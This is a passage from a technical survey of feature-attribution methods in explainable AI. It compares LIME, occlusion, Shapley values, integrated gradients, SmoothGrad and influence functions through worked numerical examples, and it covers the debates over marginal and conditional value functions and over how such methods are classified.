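The squared term measures the difference between g's output and the network's, and the weight π(z) makes altered versions count less the further they are from the original. D measures that distance, and σ sets how fast the weight falls. Ω penalizes complexity in g. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to K pieces, which they select with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit a linear model to those K pieces alone and use its coefficients as the scores.

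If removing a feature halves the weight, the four rows of the small function's table have weights of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Without the penalty, the best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of 1/3 and 1/3. If each removal instead cuts the weight to a tenth, both coefficients fall to about 0.09. With equal weights, both are 0.5. LIME's coefficients therefore range between occlusion's (0, 0) and the Shapley value's (0.5, 0.5), depending on how local the user wants the explanation to be. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights are heuristic and that the resulting scores can violate local accuracy or consistency.

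The method can still be very useful for finding problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

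LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the pieces of the input it removes, such as patches of an image. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out a patch won't reveal the reason, since every other patch is still sepia.

### Three choices that define a removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing methods can be described by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarizes the results. They consider the usual categories, including "perturbation-based", to be "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism". Here are five of their 26 methods:

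| Method | How it removes features | Behaviour it examines | How it summarizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | sets them to zero | one prediction | effect of removing one feature |
| RISE | sets them to zero | one prediction | average output when the feature is present |
| KernelSHAP | fills them in from random records | one prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME (images) | sets them to a default, such as grey | one prediction | coefficients of a linear model |
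| Permutation test | fills them in from random records | average error over a dataset | effect of removing one feature |

Occlusion and RISE differ only in the last choice, so they could share the four evaluations above. The permutation test shuffles one feature's values across all records and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. It summarizes in the same way as occlusion but explains the model as a whole rather than a single prediction.

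The choices are independent, so a developer can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Some of the 26 methods search for a small set of features that keeps the output high, or one whose removal lowers it, instead of returning scores.

The framework also identifies methods that only partly remove features. Blurring a photograph hides fine detail but leaves a mountain recognizable. LIME for tables replaces a value with a different one, such as one drawn from another income bracket, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

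### Whether surrogates are a class of their own

LIME is perturbation-based because it alters inputs, but it produces a surrogate model before it produces an attribution. The surveys that Speith compared disagree about which of these facts should decide its class, and so do later surveys. Allana and colleagues put LIME and SHAP under perturbation and mention surrogates only as a use for interpretable models. Zhong lists LIME and SHAP as attribution techniques and surrogate-based explanations as a separate family. Sarpong and Commey separate the two methods. They group LIME with occlusion and RISE, whose results depend on the choice of altered inputs, and associate KernelSHAP with the choice of value function.

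The mathematics gives little support for a separate class. Covert and colleagues show that an unpenalized linear fit reproduces other methods if one chooses suitable weights:

- Weighting only the full set and the sets that lack one feature gives occlusion's scores.
- Weighting all sets equally gives the Banzhaf value, which is the average of what a feature adds over all sets of other features.
- KernelSHAP's weights give the Shapley value.

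So occlusion is also a surrogate method, though its surrogate doesn't need to be fitted. Lundberg and Lee go further and treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) develops a shared framework in which explanations approximate the network locally. On that view, calling a method a "surrogate" doesn't distinguish it from other attribution methods.

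But fitting a model gives a measurable error, which occlusion does not. In the small function, the equally weighted fit has a constant of 0.25, so it predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 when both features are present, although the real output is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this error on the altered inputs and reporting it to the user. A large error indicates that no linear explanation fits well, even near this input.

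A surrogate also doesn't have to be linear or fitted to altered inputs. An analyst could fit a small decision tree to the network's outputs on real loan records, which would yield rules rather than scores. LIME is a surrogate method because it fits an intermediate model, and it is also perturbation-based because the data for that model come from altered inputs. The table above can record both properties because it has separate columns for removal and summary.

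### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

For tables of data, a single baseline record is often hard to justify, so analysts fill in the absent features from many records and average the outputs. There are two main ways to choose the values:

- The marginal (or interventional) value function draws them from random records, whatever the values of the features that are present: v(S) = E[f(xS, Xrest)].
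- The conditional (or observational) value function draws them only from the values that go with the features that are present: v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

Here xS stands for the applicant's own values for the features in S. If S contains only income, the marginal version combines Alex's income with anybody's debts, while the conditional version combines it with the debts of people who earn what Alex earns. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

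When features are correlated, the difference can be large. The following case adapts an example from *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023). A lender's model returns 1 if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan (x1 = 1) and 0 otherwise. It never reads x2, which records whether the applicant lives in a particular district. Half of all applicants have x1 = 1, half have x2 = 1, and the two values agree for 90% of applicants. For an applicant with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, the calculation is:

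| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(x1 only) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x2 only) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of x2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Among people who live in the district, 90% have repaid a loan, so the expected output in the conditional version is 0.9. The district therefore gets 40% of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it.

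### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the marginal version is right. They distinguish between observing a value and setting it. Observing that someone lives in the district is evidence about their past loans, but setting x2 to 1 in the model's input changes nothing else, and an analyst sets a model's inputs. By this argument, 0.2 is the wrong score for x2.

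Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but they assume that features are independent to make the calculation feasible, so KernelSHAP uses marginal expectations instead. Janzing and colleagues think this approximation is conceptually right and the definition is wrong. They therefore think it is a mistake to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately.

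Covert and colleagues defend the conditional version. They argue that because most models estimate something, such as the probability that an applicant will repay, the output for a partial record should be the best estimate from that part alone. They prove that, for a given distribution of the data, only conditional averaging obeys the laws of probability. In the example, the best prediction of the model's output from the district alone is 0.9. The marginal version gives 0.5 because it ignores the correlation.

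The conditional version also avoids unrealistic records. To compute v(x2 only), the marginal version pairs the district with no earlier repayment half the time, although only 5% of applicants have this combination. This is harmless here because the model ignores x2, but a neural network may produce odd outputs for a combination that was rare in its training data.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the underlying disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers think a feature should get credit if it influences decisions through other features. An investigator who suspects that a lender disadvantages a district might agree, since the lender's decisions track the district even though it is not an input to the model. The paper finds serious problems with both versions. The conditional one requires an additional model of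 how the features are related, and the marginal one evaluates the network on inputs unlike its training data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares the two versions on linear models and finds that marginal Shapley values are better for working out how to change a model's prediction, while conditional ones are better for scientific discovery, at least with a sparse model. On gene-activity data, a lasso model tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others, and conditional values recovered more of the truly relevant genes than marginal values did. But replacing the lasso with a model that spreads its weights over correlated features also helped marginal values recover more of them.

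This seems the right way to settle the matter, because the two scores measure different things. A score of 0.2 doesn't prove that the model uses the district, nor does a score of 0 prove that its decisions are unrelated to the district. The marginal version is the more natural choice for measuring how much each input mattered to the model's calculation, but its users still need to check whether the altered records are plausible.

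Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (February 2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (also February 2026) calls the conditional version standard and omits the marginal one. The first paper appears to be right about software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast version for decision trees, use the marginal version by default, although packages such as shapr offer many conditional estimators.

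*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead sets the known features to their values and lets the effects carry over to the features they cause, which requires knowing the causal relations between features. A cruder option draws each absent feature separately, which breaks even the correlations among the absent features. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations from this option the clearest, although it produces the least realistic records, so clarity is evidently a poor guide to choosing a value function.

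### Cost

Occlusion takes one extra run per feature, or per position of the square. Moving a 64-pixel square across a 224-pixel photograph in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 runs. Exact Shapley values require every set of features, so the number of runs doubles with each extra feature. Averaging over background records multiplies the number of runs by the number of records. For Alex, 64 sets with 100 background records each would take about 6,400 runs of a very small network.

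Sampling makes larger cases feasible. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 altered inputs, but about ten minutes to explain one image classification by the Inception network. Hardware has improved since then, but gradient methods still need less computation, because even integrated gradients usually needs far fewer runs of the model than RISE. Sampling also adds noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues blame for the speckles in several of their heatmaps.

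Developers can avoid most of the computation by exploiting the model's structure or by training a second network to predict the scores. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute Shapley values without evaluating every set of features. A trained explainer such as CXPlain returns scores in a single pass. It is trained to reproduce scores that an analyst computed by removing features, so its target quantity comes from perturbation even though it explains new inputs without altering them.

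### Unnatural inputs and calibration

Altering an input can add evidence as well as remove it. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a classifier may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background as a balloon. An attribution based on that output would partly reflect the shape of the mask.

*Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) examines a less visible form of this problem. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Perturbation-based methods treat a fall in confidence as a measure of importance, which is misleading if the classifier is poorly calibrated on the altered inputs.

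The calibration error is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. For ResNet-50 on photographs with parts set to zero, the error reached 0.42 at the worst level of removal. For a simple network on a credit dataset, with missing values replaced by the mean, it reached 0.48. Ordinary recalibration on unaltered data didn't reliably help, and on the credit data it raised the worst error to 0.60.

Decker and colleagues also prove how this error enters a global explanation. Suppose we measure the value of a set of features by how much it reduces the model's average error (its cross-entropy loss). That value splits into three parts:

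v(S) = bias of the starting prediction + information about the true category − calibration error.

Poor calibration therefore makes a set of features look less useful than the information in the model's output would justify. For individual predictions, the paper proves an upper limit on how far miscalibration can distort the scores, but the limit is too loose to be informative, so the argument about individual predictions rests on the experiments. At 95% confidence, the limit on the mean squared difference is at least 4.9, but Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so this difference can't exceed 4 anyway.

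Their remedy, ReCalX, adjusts the network's confidence according to how much of the input is missing. It divides the raw category scores by a number called a temperature before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the network less confident, but the order of the categories never changes. ReCalX learns a separate temperature for each level of removal from 200 examples, with ten altered versions of each. The worst error fell from 0.42 to 0.01 for ResNet-50 and from 0.48 to 0.05 on the credit data.

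Recalibration also improved the explanations. On an electricity dataset, deleting the three highest-ranked features and then retraining the network increased its loss by 33% with the recalibrated ranking, compared with 24% with the original. Scores from LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion-style removal also became more stable under small changes to the input. For LIME on the image network DenseNet-121, the largest change in scores fell by about a third.

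ReCalX corrects the model's outputs for partial inputs but doesn't make those inputs more natural. The correction changes the value function and therefore the target quantity. The new scores describe corrected probabilities that the deployed model never returns. They suit someone who wants to know which features carry information about the true category, but an auditor who needs to know how the deployed model reacts to missing data would want the uncorrected outputs.

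## When gradients and perturbations compute the same quantity

Six methods produce only two different attributions for the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) at the input (1, 1). Gradient times input, epsilon-LRP and occlusion give (0, 0), while integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). Each group contains one gradient-based method, one propagation-rule method and one perturbation-based method, so knowing a method's mechanism doesn't help predict its scores here.

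The groups change at other inputs. With the baseline still at (0, 0), the scores are:

| Method | Mechanism | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0.5) | At (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradient | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Epsilon-LRP | propagation rule | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Occlusion | perturbation | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Integrated gradients | gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.2, 0.2) |
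| DeepLIFT (rescale) | propagation rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (2/3, 1/3) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| Shapley value | perturbation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.2, 0.2) |

At (1, 0.5), the output is 1. It stays at 1 without x2 but falls to 0.5 without x1, so occlusion gives x1 a score of 0.5 and no longer agrees with gradient times input. The Shapley value of x1 is 0.75, the average of the 1 it adds when it comes first and the 0.5 it adds when it comes after x2. Along the line from the baseline, the slope is 1 for the first two-thirds and 0 after that, so integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2/3.

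All six methods agree at (0.2, 0.2) because the function equals x1 + x2 there and at every altered input they use, so each method returns the feature's own value. A few matching heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that two methods compute the same quantity, since the network may be almost linear around those inputs.

Some of the agreements in the table have a general explanation. Epsilon-LRP matches gradient times input in any ReLU network that meets the conditions given by Ancona and colleagues. DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients whenever a network applies one nonlinear function to one weighted sum, because the average slope between two points is the change in output divided by the change in input. For networks in general, Sarpong and Commey list this match only in the limit of very small changes from the baseline.

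Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a looser connection for smooth models. Any attribution that is complete, linear and sensitive, and that doesn't change too abruptly, equals gradient times input plus a remainder. They suggest that known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to all these methods. That depends on the size of the remainder, which can be large. At (1, 1), gradient times input is 0, so the remainder is the whole score from integrated gradients. (The small function has a kink, but rounding it slightly would barely change these numbers.)

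### Two ways for a feature to be half present

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ at (1, 0.5), yet they come from the same formula. Suppose each feature j is present with probability pj, independently of the others, and let F(p1, ..., pd) be the average output. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proved that

φi = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂pi (t, ..., t) dt,

a result that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses to compute Shapley values. The formula averages the slope of F along the straight line from "all features absent" to "all features present". In other words, the Shapley value is integrated gradients applied to F instead of to the network.

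At the input (1, 0.5), F(p1, p2) = p1 + 0.5 × p2 − 0.5 × p1 × p2. Its slope with respect to p1 is 1 − 0.5 × p2, which averages 0.75 as p2 goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients and Owen's formula differ only in how they treat a partly included feature. Halfway along the line, integrated gradients halves every feature's value, which gives an output of f(0.5, 0.25) = 0.75. Owen's formula instead treats each feature as fully present half the time and absent the other half, so it averages four outputs and gets (0 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.625.

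Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree for functions in which features may multiply one another but no feature multiplies itself. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) notes that F is the only function of this form with the right outputs when every feature is fully present or absent. A network of this form must therefore equal F, so integrated gradients returns its Shapley values. For x1 × x2, for example, both methods give each feature half of the product.

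Shapley values also lead to integrated gradients if one cuts each feature into small pieces, treats each piece as a separate feature, and adds up the pieces' Shapley values. At (1, 0.5), x1 makes two pieces of 0.5 and x2 makes one. Any two of the three pieces bring the output to 1, so they are interchangeable and get 1/3 each. x1 therefore gets 2/3 and x2 gets 1/3, the same as with integrated gradients. As the pieces shrink, the result approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley devised for infinitely divisible quantities. Integrated gradients is this value applied to a network. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) describes work by Belahcen and Mussard (2026) that uses such pieces to explain the change in output between two inputs.

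Because of these links, analysts can estimate Shapley values with either mechanism:

- *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) uses Owen's formula without any gradients of the network. It includes each of the other features with probability t, records how much adding feature i changes the output, and averages over different values of t.
- *TN-SHAP-G* fits a surrogate to F and gets Shapley values, as well as scores for interactions between features, from the surrogate's derivatives.
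- Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), whom Fanale also discusses, describe the Shapley value as an average over one path for each order of the features. Integrating the network's slopes along those paths gives the same result as switching features on one at a time.
- Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) also follow paths, but they estimate the gradients from outputs alone, so their method works on a model that returns only answers.

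A survey could defensibly file the last of these under gradients or under perturbations.

### How methods share out interactions

According to Fanale, Deng and colleagues (2024) rewrite fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and Shapley values, as different ways of allocating "Taylor interaction effects". A Taylor series writes the output as a constant plus terms that depend on how far the features are from the baseline. A term such as 3 × x1 involves only one feature, and all the methods in the table below would give it to x1 in full. They differ over terms that involve several features. Take x1 × x2², with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), where the term is worth 1:

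| Method | Score for x1 | Score for x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Occlusion gives each feature the whole product term, because removing either feature makes the term zero. Gradient times input gives each feature the whole term multiplied by that feature's exponent. Shapley values split the term equally between the features, while integrated gradients splits it in proportion to their exponents. The last two methods therefore agree on x1 × x2 but not on x1 × x2².

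Unlike the label "perturbation-based", such a description predicts the scores. But a Taylor series can't represent a function on both sides of a kink. For example, the series of the small function at (0, 0) is x1 + x2, which gives 2 at (1, 1) instead of 1. For a ReLU network, the description therefore holds only close to the baseline, unless the analyst smooths the network first.

### Why C-LIME and SmoothGrad match

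In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) found that a method that only queries the model matches one that uses its gradients. This match holds at every input, unlike most of the agreements in the first table.

C-LIME is a simplified LIME for continuous features that only needs to query the model. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, whereas LIME deletes pieces of the input. It then runs the model on the noisy copies and fits a linear model to the outputs by ordinary least squares, using the coefficients as attribution scores. The fit has no complexity penalty and weights all copies equally, since they already cluster around the original input. SmoothGrad can use the same copies, but it averages the network's gradients and ignores the outputs.

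To see why the gradient and perturbation calculations match for a single feature, let a be a noisy copy of x, and let p(a) be the height of the bell curve at a.

1. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which is σ².
2. The covariance is the average of (a − x) × f(a), or ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da.
3. For a bell curve, p′(a) = −(a − x) p(a) / σ². We can therefore replace (a − x) p(a) with −σ² p′(a), and the covariance becomes −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da.
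4. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f. The covariance is then σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da, which is σ² times the average slope of f.
5. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad's expected score.

The result of steps 2 to 4 is Stein's lemma. With several features and independent noise, the same argument works for each feature. For the small function at (1, 1) with σ = 1, both methods have an expected score of about 0.24 per feature, the probability that the noise brings the sum of the inputs below 1.

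Agarwal and colleagues state their theorem for any function, but step 4 fails if the function jumps. Suppose a bank's model returns 1 for applicants who pay on time at least 80% of the time and 0 for everyone else, and one applicant's rate is exactly 80%. The slope is 0 on both sides of the threshold, so SmoothGrad gives the payment rate a score of 0, but C-LIME fits a line with a slope of about 0.4/σ. The theorem covers ReLU networks, which don't jump, but not decision trees, whose output changes only in jumps.

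The match also depends on what C-LIME leaves out, and the theorem does not cover standard LIME. If the fit includes a penalty of λ times the squared coefficients, every score is multiplied by σ² / (σ² + λ), which shrinks the scores but keeps their ranking the same.

### Same expected scores, different costs

The two methods have the same expected score, but their scores can differ in practice because each averages over a limited number of random copies. Agarwal and colleagues prove upper limits on how many copies are enough. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and with the number of features times that logarithm for C-LIME. C-LIME's limit grows faster because each query returns a single number, while each backward pass in SmoothGrad returns a slope for every feature. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so C-LIME would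 need more than 150,000 queries just to determine its coefficients, whereas SmoothGrad usually needs about 50 copies.

Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks with ten units per hidden layer on three datasets: simulated points with two features, Polish company records for predicting bankruptcy, and online shopping sessions. The average distance between the two explanations shrank as the number of copies grew, and about 100 copies were enough for a close match. This is far below the theoretical limits, but none of the datasets had more than 15 features.

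Less noise made the methods converge faster, although the theoretical limit for C-LIME rises as the noise approaches zero. The worst-case proof may explain this mismatch. Convergence was slower on a bankruptcy model with 86% accuracy than on one with 96%.

They also prove that both methods are robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar expected scores. If the network's gradient never exceeds G, moving the input by a distance D changes the expected scores by at most D × G / (2σ), regardless of the number of features. To test this, they altered each test record slightly to make ten neighbours and measured the largest change in the explanation. The change approached 0 as the number of copies grew, and SmoothGrad levelled off sooner and at a lower value.

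So a variant of LIME can be provably robust, which is useful because LIME has often been criticized for instability. But the robustness comes from averaging over inputs, and a larger σ strengthens the guarantee by including more distant ones. With enough noise, Alex and a very different applicant would get nearly the same explanation.

### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* extends the comparison to eight methods. Each one fits a linear model to the network around an input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, meaning how they alter the input, and in their loss, meaning what the linear model has to match. With a baseline of zero, the paper's classification comes to this:

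| Method | How the input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | bell-curve noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | bell-curve noise | slopes |
| Plain gradient | bell-curve noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated gradients | all features shrink by one random factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | all features shrink by one factor that approaches 1 | slopes |
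| LIME | random features go to zero, with more weight on small changes | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | random features go to zero, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time goes to zero | drop in output |

A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so the best fit to the network's slopes is their average over the altered inputs. With Gaussian noise, this average is SmoothGrad. For integrated gradients, the slopes are with respect to the shrinking factor, so the chain rule multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value.

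All features have to share one factor. If each had its own, the method would average over the rectangle between baseline and input instead of the line. The small function's attributions at (1, 0.5) would then be (0.75, 0.375), which sum to 1.125 instead of 1.

C-LIME and SmoothGrad differ only in the last column, and Stein's lemma shows that they compute the same quantity on average. For the other methods in the table, the neighbourhood affects the explanation more than whether the method uses gradients. The paper compared explanations on life-expectancy data from the World Health Organization and on home-equity credit applications. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar scores. Integrated gradients and gradient times input resembled LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion more than they resembled SmoothGrad and the plain gradient.

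### Methods the framework leaves out

The framework leaves out guided backpropagation, the deconvolutional network, LRP, DeepLIFT, and Grad-CAM and two of its relatives. LRP and DeepLIFT lack implementation invariance, which any approximation of a function must have, so there is a sound reason to exclude their rules in general. But in a ReLU network, epsilon-LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input, which the framework includes. The framework therefore excludes LRP as a procedure but still covers some of the scores it produces.

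The paper excludes Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on the grounds that their scores are independent of the model. There is good evidence of this for guided backpropagation, but the claim is hard to defend for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* also proves that no explanation is accurate everywhere, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over the whole input space. If a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood well, its error is at least d in some other neighbourhood. The proof builds this second neighbourhood so that it includes the input where the explanation's error is largest.

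Every linear model differs from the small function by at least 0.25 somewhere between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An explanation fitted close to (1, 1) predicts a constant output of 1, which is exact nearby but off by 1 at the baseline.

The theorem is true but not very surprising, since the second neighbourhood can extend as far from the original input as necessary. It doesn't show that explanations fail on inputs that matter in practice. It is useful because it shows that we can't say which method is best without specifying the neighbourhood. The paper's tests also show this. Integrated gradients, gradient times input, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did better when features were set to zero, whereas SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did better when noise was added.

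The paper proposes choosing methods by whether their explanation of a linear model recovers the model itself. For f(x) = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights, and the other five methods return each weight times its feature. The paper therefore recommends the first three for continuous data, or integrated gradients and gradient times input without the final multiplication.

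This criterion favours sensitivity over apportionment. For dividing Alex's score among the six facts, the final multiplication is correct.

### Can methods from different categories be equivalent?

Søgaard claims that no method in one of his four categories can be equivalent to a method in another. He argues that the categories rest on different component functions, so a forward method cannot be a backward one. C-LIME and SmoothGrad look like a counterexample, because they have the same expected scores for every network without jumps. SmoothGrad is a backward method because it needs a backward pass, while C-LIME only runs the model forward. (Whether C-LIME counts as local or global depends on how one resolves Søgaard's inconsistent treatment of LIME, but it is a forward method either way.)

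Søgaard's best reply is that he classifies procedures, not outputs. Fitting a line to outputs and averaging slopes are different procedures even if they produce the same numbers, just as two sorting algorithms are different even though they return the same list. He could add that C-LIME and SmoothGrad match only on average, so their scores differ slightly in any actual run.

The claim still fails despite the point about averages, because software can also compute exact gradients in the forward direction. It does this by computing slopes alongside the values at each layer, which takes about one pass per feature. This method has no backward function, so it is a forward method under his definition, but its scores are identical to those of the backward pass.

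Distinguishing procedures from outputs does save the claim, but makes it less useful. If equivalent methods must use the same kinds of component, the claim follows from the definitions and rules out nothing that a researcher might hope to discover. But Søgaard writes that consistent classification "prunes the search space of possible equivalences", and he cites those of Ancona and colleagues among the equivalences already found. A researcher who pruned the search in this way would never have looked for the match between C-LIME and SmoothGrad.

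### GRALIS

GRALIS, Fanale's method, combines both mechanisms in one formula. To score feature i, it takes each set S of other features, moves i and the features in S together from the baseline to the input while keeping the rest at the baseline, and integrates the gradient for i along that path. It then averages these integrals over all the sets, weighting each by its Shapley weight multiplied by a second weight that is largest when S is close to the baseline.

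The combination isn't necessarily complete, even though its parts are. For the small function at (1, 1), with the second weight equal for all sets, x1 gets 1 when it moves alone and 0.5 when both features move, so its score is 0.75. By symmetry, x2 also gets 0.75, and the total is 1.5 instead of 1.

For x1 × x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give (0.5, 0.5). GRALIS, which combines the two methods, gives (0.25, 0.25), because x1 gets 0 when it moves alone and 0.5 when both features move. Fanale proves more generally that, for functions in which no feature multiplies itself, an interaction among d features contributes only 1/d of its true value to the total.

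The second weight has a formula similar to LIME's, but it favours sets near the baseline, whereas LIME favours altered inputs near the original. Fanale shows that this weight can also break symmetry. For x1 × x2 at (1, 2), with a width of 1, the scores are about 0.12 and 0.38, although the Shapley value of each feature is 1. Making the weight very wide or very narrow does not turn GRALIS into KernelSHAP or LIME. Fanale acknowledges all of this and reports that on images of breast tissue the scores missed the required total by about 0.40.

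The paper's more general result is that any attribution that depends linearly and continuously on a set of contributions is a weighted sum or integral of them. Shapley values, integrated gradients, some versions of LIME, and a version of Grad-CAM without its final step all have this form. But each method uses its own contributions and weights, which can even differ from feature to feature, so methods that share this form don't necessarily compute the same quantity.

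Fanale's practical motivation comes from a benchmark by Gevaert and colleagues (2022), in which gradient-based methods and methods that remove whole regions did well on different measures of faithfulness. A combined method might do well on both sets of measures, but Fanale leaves testing this to future work.

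## The same mechanisms applied to examples, concepts, counterfactuals and model parts

So far, every method has scored input features. But an analyst can also delete a training record or replace the value of a neuron and measure the effect, and can take derivatives with respect to either. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, classify methods for three kinds of object: input features, training examples, and components such as neurons or attention heads (the parallel units in a transformer's attention layers). They argue that three research communities use the same techniques but have worked largely apart. Explainable AI studies features, data-centric AI studies training examples, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks, studies components. With one method per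 cell, their table looks like this:

| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, direct | occlusion | leave-one-out retraining | causal tracing (activation patching) |
| Perturbation, Shapley | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Perturbation, other game theory | Banzhaf interaction index | Data Banzhaf | – |
| Perturbation, learned mask | L2X | – | subnetwork pruning |
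| Gradient, first-order | plain gradient | GradDot | attribution patching |
| Gradient, second-order | integrated Hessians | influence functions | – |
| Gradient, along a path | integrated gradients | TracIn | attribution path patching |
| Linear approximation | LIME | datamodels | COAR |

Some methods in the same row are only loosely similar. In the row for paths, integrated gradients follows a line of inputs from the baseline to the real input, TracIn follows the model's parameters through training, and path patching follows the connections between components. Zhang, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the three use different definitions of a path. The last row also overlaps with perturbation, because LIME and datamodels get the data for their linear fits by removing parts of the input or training examples, respectively.

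### Removing training records

Leave-one-out retraining deletes one training record, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how the output changes. Like occlusion, it can miss the effect of duplicated information. Suppose a lender's model returns 1 for Alex if the most similar past applicant repaid, and 0 otherwise. That applicant repaid and everyone else defaulted, but the applicant's record appears twice in the data by mistake. Deleting either copy leaves the other, so both copies score 0, even though deleting both would change the output from 1 to 0.

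*Data Shapley* (2019) applies the Shapley formula to this problem. Records replace features, and v(S) becomes the performance of a model trained only on the records in S. If performance means the output for Alex, and a model with no records returns 0, each copy gets 0.5 and the other records get 0. With a third copy, each copy would get 1/3. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes the scores' dependence on one fixed dataset as a fundamental limitation.

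Data Shapley usually measures a training record's worth to the model in general, rather than explaining a single output. According to *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), the payoff in data valuation is how well the model fits the test data. Data Shapley also takes much more computation than scoring features, because it requires training a new model for every set of records instead of running an existing network more times. Twenty records would take about a million training runs, so in practice people use approximations.

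### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a record without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to neural networks. The gradients here are with respect to the model's parameters (its weights and biases) instead of its inputs. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on one example, and training minimizes the average loss over n training examples. The influence of a training example z on a test example t is

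I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula comes from four steps:

1. Give z slightly more weight in training than the other examples.
2. The best parameters then move by −H⁻¹ ∇L(z) per unit of extra weight. The gradient gives the direction in which z pulls, and H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the training data as a whole resist.
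3. Multiply this movement by the slope of the test loss to get the change in loss on t.
4. Removing z means changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in the test loss is −I(z, t)/n.

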